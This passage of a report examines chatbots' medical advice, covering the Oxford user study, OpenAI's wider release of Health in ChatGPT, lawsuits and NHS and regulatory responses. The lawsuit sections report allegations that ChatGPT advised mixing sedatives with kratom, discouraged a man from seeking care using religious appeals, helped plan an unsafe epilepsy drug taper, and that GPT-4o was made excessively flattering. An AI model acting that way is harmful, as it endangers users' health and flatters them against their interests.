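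The Oxford participants had also left out relevant suggestions, but unlike these doctors, they gained nothing overall from the chatbot. Medical training may have helped the doctors ask better questions and recognise useful answers. But they also had a much newer model, and comparing the two studies can't separate these explanations. Laypeople are unlikely to be better than doctors at picking out the advice that matters, so a newer model could give better advice without improving people's decisions as much.

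### How the studies compare

The table includes the earlier German trial by Kopka and colleagues, in which people chose where to seek care before and after reading ChatGPT's advice. None of the studies has all four features needed to test the Oxford result directly on current systems.

| Study | Members of the public | Own health concerns | Model released in 2026 | Comparison without a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
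| Oxford study | Yes | No | No (GPT-4o) | Yes |
| Kopka and colleagues | Yes | No | No (ChatGPT, early 2024) | Only the same people's first answers |
| *SymptomAI* | Yes | Yes | No (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | No |
| Tan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | No |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No (GPT-4o mini) | No |
| Hua and colleagues | No | No | Yes (GPT-5.5 and others) | No |
| Vatanparvar and colleagues | No | No | Yes (Claude Opus 4.8 and others) | No |
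| Wu and colleagues | No (101 doctors) | No | Yes (GPT-5.4) | Yes |

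## July to December 2026: general release, lawsuits and the response of health bodies

On 23 July 2026 OpenAI began opening its health section to all adult users in the United States, under the name Health in ChatGPT. A limited group had been testing it since January. On 22 July Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, had sued the company over medical advice from an older version of ChatGPT. He asked a court in San Francisco to pause the rollout until outside auditors had checked the product's safety.

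### What changed since January

The January version kept health conversations and connected medical records in a separate section of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 70% of the health-related conversations of people with access took place outside that section. Health questions often came up during other tasks, such as planning meals around a food allergy. At a press briefing, a member of the product team gave the figure as a share of people rather than conversations, saying that "more than 70% of them" still had health conversations in the main chat, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reported. The written statistic is probably the more reliable.

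OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT use connected information in any conversation. By default, users must give permission each time, but they can turn this requirement off. The change removes much of the separation that OpenAI had presented as a safeguard in January. The company still promises not to use connected records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its foundation models or target advertising. Conversations that don't use connected data follow the user's ordinary ChatGPT settings, so someone who only types in their symptoms doesn't get this extra protection.

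The 70% figure also matters for research because the Mount Sinai researchers had tested ChatGPT Health through its own section, which even people with access used for less than a third of their health conversations.

The Oxford group saw that people leave out facts the chatbot needs, a problem that connected records could partly solve. A record can supply a past illness or a current prescription without the user having to remember it, but it can't show that a headache began suddenly ten minutes ago. Extra data can also mislead a chatbot. In the Mount Sinai test, adding normal blood results stopped ChatGPT Health from showing its crisis banner to a suicidal patient. OpenAI warns that a record may list a medicine the person has stopped taking.

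### From 230 million people to 300 million

OpenAI now said that more than 300 million people a week asked ChatGPT health-related questions. Fierce Healthcare compared this with 230 million in January, a rise of about 30%. It is unclear when the growth happened, because *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) still gave the figure as 230 million on 18 June, probably repeating the January number. OpenAI also changed its wording from "health and wellness" questions to "health-related" ones without defining either term, so part of the rise could come from a different way of counting.

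eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026) misreports the 300 million people as 300 million questions. That number is far too low for questions, since OpenAI reports billions of health messages a week. The figure also covers ChatGPT as a whole, so it does not show how many people use ChatGPT Health.

### The evidence OpenAI offered

Free users got GPT-5.5 Instant, and paying users got GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called its strongest model yet for health. The company reported that every GPT-5.6 model scored higher than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of difficult health tasks.

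The most informative test appears in the June post. OpenAI asked doctors to reply to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of doctors reviewed 3,500 replies from these doctors and several models, and rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the doctors and the older models. It also missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for information it needed.

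The comparison is demanding in one respect, since few patients get an unhurried written reply from a doctor. But the panel judged only the replies, not what a worried person would do after reading them. Google's trial of a chatbot for preparing appointments had found no significant correlation between doctors' ratings of a conversation and the ratings given by the person who took part in it.

OpenAI also monitors ordinary health conversations for possible factual errors. It reported that the share of replies with at least one flagged problem had fallen by 71% in two months. The company did not give the starting rate, so readers cannot tell how often users still received flagged replies. The share could have fallen from 10% to about 3%, for example, or from 1% to about 0.3%.

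At the July briefing, Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health products, told reporters that the latest GPT-5 models correctly sent people to emergency care more than 99% of the time and avoided sending them there unnecessarily 99% of the time. If this holds outside the company's own tests, it is a large improvement on the Mount Sinai result. But Fierce Healthcare does not report how many cases OpenAI used or how it chose them, and the choice of cases can change the result a great deal. The Mount Sinai figure for missed emergencies fell from 52% to 17% when the researchers added four textbook illnesses.

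GPT-5.5 has done worse in outside tests. The model underestimated the urgency of about 10% of the urgent stages in CARE-Bench and 8% of the high-risk cases in a test of breathing problems. Neither test used OpenAI's cases or its exact definition of an emergency, so the results don't refute OpenAI's 99% figure.

Alexander's second figure also leaves out a common kind of over-triage. It counts only unnecessary trips to emergency care, but GPT-5.5's usual mistake in CARE-Bench was to recommend seeing a professional too soon. A chatbot could score 99% on Alexander's measure and still send many people to a GP when they could have stayed at home.

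Even a 1% error rate affects many people at this scale. Suppose that one in a thousand of the 300 million people who ask each week has an emergency, and that Alexander's rates apply to all of them. ChatGPT would miss about 3,000 of the 300,000 emergencies every week. It would also send about 3 million people to emergency care unnecessarily, ten times the number who needed it. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and everyday questions are probably easier than test cases, but the example shows why a company needs to report both how common emergencies are in real use and how often its model recognises them.

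#### Testing with users

Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions the Oxford study or describes a trial in which members of the public made decisions with and without the chatbot. Bean and colleagues wanted that kind of evidence before release. OpenAI says doctors "extensively tested" the product first.

The company had six months of use by real people, which counts as testing with users in a looser sense. It reported where these people asked their questions and quoted one, a programme manager who felt "less lost" in a long medical history. It did not report whether they went to the right place for care. The Oxford participants had also thought well of GPT-4o, although it had not helped them.

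At the briefing, Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a paediatrician who helps lead OpenAI's network of doctors, made an argument close to the Oxford group's. Soskin Hicks said that answering textbook questions is not enough, and that a model has to handle real users' questions, including ones that are "ambiguous, messy, noisy and underspecified". OpenAI therefore accepts the criticism of exam questions, but it differs from the Oxford group in its remedy, which is more realistic scenarios scored by doctors.

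### Lawsuits over medical advice

In four lawsuits reported between May and October 2026, users or their families allege that ChatGPT gave harmful medical advice. A news search in early December found no ruling in these cases, although court records may show steps that journalists have not covered.

#### Sam Nelson

The family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an accidental overdose in 2025, sued OpenAI on 12 May. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), they allege that on the day of the overdose ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant-based drug, and suggested he could add Benadryl, an antihistamine. The family says the chatbot at first refused to discuss drug use, and that a newer model began coaching him in 2024.

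The plaintiffs are suing for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They also rely on a California law that bars AI systems from making their medical advice appear to come from a licensed professional. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking. It said the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that the chatbot is not a substitute for medical care.

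The family wants the court to make OpenAI pause its healthcare products. In Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, their lawyer calls ChatGPT "a de facto medical triage system" and demands rigorous scientific testing and independent oversight before ChatGPT Health continues.

#### Scott Winters

Winters's case is the closest to the question the Oxford group studied, because it concerns whether to seek care for new symptoms. He consulted GPT-4o about recurrent dizzy spells in 2025. ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters report, describes his allegation that the chatbot told him to limit his movement and stay at home. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, it said this was probably nothing dangerous. He went into hospital the next day with a pulmonary embolism. According to the complaint, his doctors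 thought his lack of movement had probably caused it.

He also alleges that over the months the chatbot stopped advising him to see a professional and appealed to his faith with phrases such as "Even this is under God's watch". He says that after his hospital stay it urged him to skip the rehabilitation his doctors recommended. The lawyers' press release, Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, lists eight claims, including negligence and breaches of California's consumer protection and privacy laws. It also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without authorisation.

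OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that people should never use it as a substitute for medical care. Pusateri added that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies a bigger problem. When a reporter asked about the lawsuit at the July briefing, Alexander said that hundreds of millions of people already look for health information online each day, and that AI "can really make that experience better" by giving them clearer answers.

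The Oxford experiment tested that last claim, at least for the models of 2024. Its control group looked for information in their usual ways, mostly online, and named relevant conditions more often than the chatbot users did. Newer models may have reversed this, but OpenAI's posts contain no comparison with people searching on their own.

Several reports made the case sound more unusual than it is. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* described Winters's suit as reportedly the first to claim harmful medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot. The Nelson family had already made such a claim in May, if advice on drug doses and combinations counts as medical. eWeek wrote that Winters filed the suit in Florida, where he lives, but he filed it in California.

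#### The October cases

Bowen Wan, a Chinese citizen who lived in Seattle and had severe epilepsy, died early in 2026. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, reports that she had been lonely, had lost her job and sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. She had been cutting her dose of lamotrigine, which prevents seizures, in a way that doctors said was unsafe.

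On 27 October, parents sued OpenAI over the death of their daughter, who had epilepsy. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegations that ChatGPT designed the schedule for reducing her drug and was in effect practising medicine without a licence. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, her dose fell from 400 milligrams a day to zero, and that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death.

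The fourth suit concerns mental health. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice*, the plaintiff alleges that the chatbot broke California law by advising a man on his treatment, and that the advice led to a crisis.

#### What the Oxford study could add in court

Reports of the Nelson and Winters complaints do not mention the Oxford study, although both sets of plaintiffs want independent checks on the product. The study would be of limited use to either side. Its ten scenarios included pulmonary embolism and its models included GPT-4o, but its participants had brief conversations in 2024 about invented patients. Winters describes months of conversation with a chatbot that identified him as a pastor. OpenAI also released an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then withdrew it.

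The study's main result compares group averages, but a court has to decide what happened to one person. Chatbot users did not choose significantly worse care than the control group, but some of them could still have been harmed while others benefited. To win, Winters would probably need to show that he would have gone to hospital sooner without ChatGPT, and no experiment on other people can establish that.

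Claims of unlicensed practice raise the separate question of whether the chatbot behaved like a doctor. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is not a doctor doesn't settle this, because the plaintiffs agree. They complain that ChatGPT, in the words of Winters's lawyer Matthew Bergman, "acted like a medical authority while having none of the responsibility".

The age of the models is also a problem for the plaintiffs. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February, so harm from its advice is weak evidence for halting a product that runs on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Winters also wants the court to make ChatGPT end a conversation when someone needs immediate medical help. That might stop a chatbot from burying an urgent warning under other suggestions, but only if the chatbot recognised the emergency, which Winters says it failed to do.

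### The NHS and the "GP in your pocket"

In Britain, the government plans to put AI medical advice into the NHS App. Pulse describes the planned tool as an AI-enabled "GP in your pocket" that would handle non-urgent enquiries by 2028. The government published the plan in 2025, before the Oxford paper came out, and Pulse does not mention the study when discussing the plan.

The study is still directly relevant, because the NHS tool would help people choose where to seek care, which is close to the Oxford participants' task. Calling the tool "non-urgent" will not keep emergencies away from it, because people have to judge the urgency before they open it, and someone with a blood clot in the lung may well think their problem is non-urgent. Oxford participants who chose wrongly, with or without a chatbot, tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had.

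The NHS website, which was popular with the Oxford control group, is also an obvious comparison for the new tool. A trial could randomly assign people to use the tool or the website and record where they decided to go for care. This would show whether the tool improves on what the public already has.

Pulse reports that analysis by the Health Foundation, a charity that researches health and care in the UK, suggested patients might resist the feature. Many people ask ChatGPT about their health, but choosing to consult a chatbot is different from having a health service direct you to one. Patients may fear that it will make it harder to see a GP.

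The charity returned to the subject on 9 November in an interview with Joseph Alderman, an anaesthetist and researcher. The Health Foundation's *From chatbots to clinics* (2026) presents AI in its summary as "unlocking access to health information for patients" and asks how the NHS can prepare for it. The summary does not mention the Oxford study.

### Teaching the public

Patient Safety Learning, a British charity that campaigns for safer care, uses the study to argue that someone needs to teach the public how to use commercial chatbots. Its chief digital officer, Flashman (2026), wrote in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* on 30 November that the study's results "deserve significant attention from us all", and asked whether the NHS should help with the teaching.

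The idea came out of workshops the charity held in October. Participants reported that patients now use AI where they once used Google, and that they use it to prepare for appointments, write complaints and criticise their treatment plans as well as to ask about symptoms. Flashman acknowledges that it is not the NHS's role to teach people to use commercial products, but patients will use them anyway.

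Flashman is also struck by how freely people share their data. In 2016 NHS England closed Care.data, a programme to join up patients' records, after years of criticism and up to 1.5 million opt-outs. Many of the same patients now paste test results and lists of medicines into chatbots run by foreign companies, outside the legal safeguards that covered the NHS programme. Lessons could usefully cover data sharing as well as how to describe a symptom.

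Flashman calls the Oxford experiment the largest user study yet of chatbots giving medical advice to the public. That was out of date by November, because Google's *SymptomAI* had involved more than ten times as many people.

There is some evidence that teaching works. In the Chinese trial, people who had watched short video lessons described their health needs better to a chatbot. Lessons in what to include might also have helped the Oxford participants who left out symptoms. But to help those who ignored a chatbot's good suggestions, a course would also have to teach people to judge medical advice, which is much harder.

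Lessons also reach people one at a time, and perhaps not those who need them most. In China, they helped people in rural areas less than people in cities. *SymptomAI* showed that a company can make its chatbot interview people better by changing the chatbot's instructions, which benefits every user at once. Teaching the public is a sensible addition, particularly on privacy, but it should not excuse developers from improving how their chatbots talk with users.

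### Regulators and the California lawsuit

The Oxford authors directed their call for testing with real users at regulators as well as developers. A medicines regulator's power to demand such tests depends largely on whether the product is a medical device. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency decides this. There, as in the European Union and the United States, the decision depends mainly on the company's intended purpose for the software. Diagnosing or treating disease is a medical purpose, while giving general information usually isn't.

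This gives practical importance to the statement OpenAI's executives repeated at the July briefing, that ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A regulator can consider both the disclaimer and how a company promotes its product. OpenAI advertises that its models have become better at recognising when someone may need urgent care, which is hard to separate from triage.

The clearest action by an American authority was a lawsuit against OpenAI by California's attorney general, not a step by a health regulator. KSBY News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported on 17 November that the suit accused the company of making deceptive claims about safety and developing models that could put the public at risk. These accusations extend well beyond medical advice and are linked to the Oxford study only by timing. The case could still affect health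 products if the court examines how OpenAI supports its statements about safety, such as the 99% figure that Alexander gave reporters in July.
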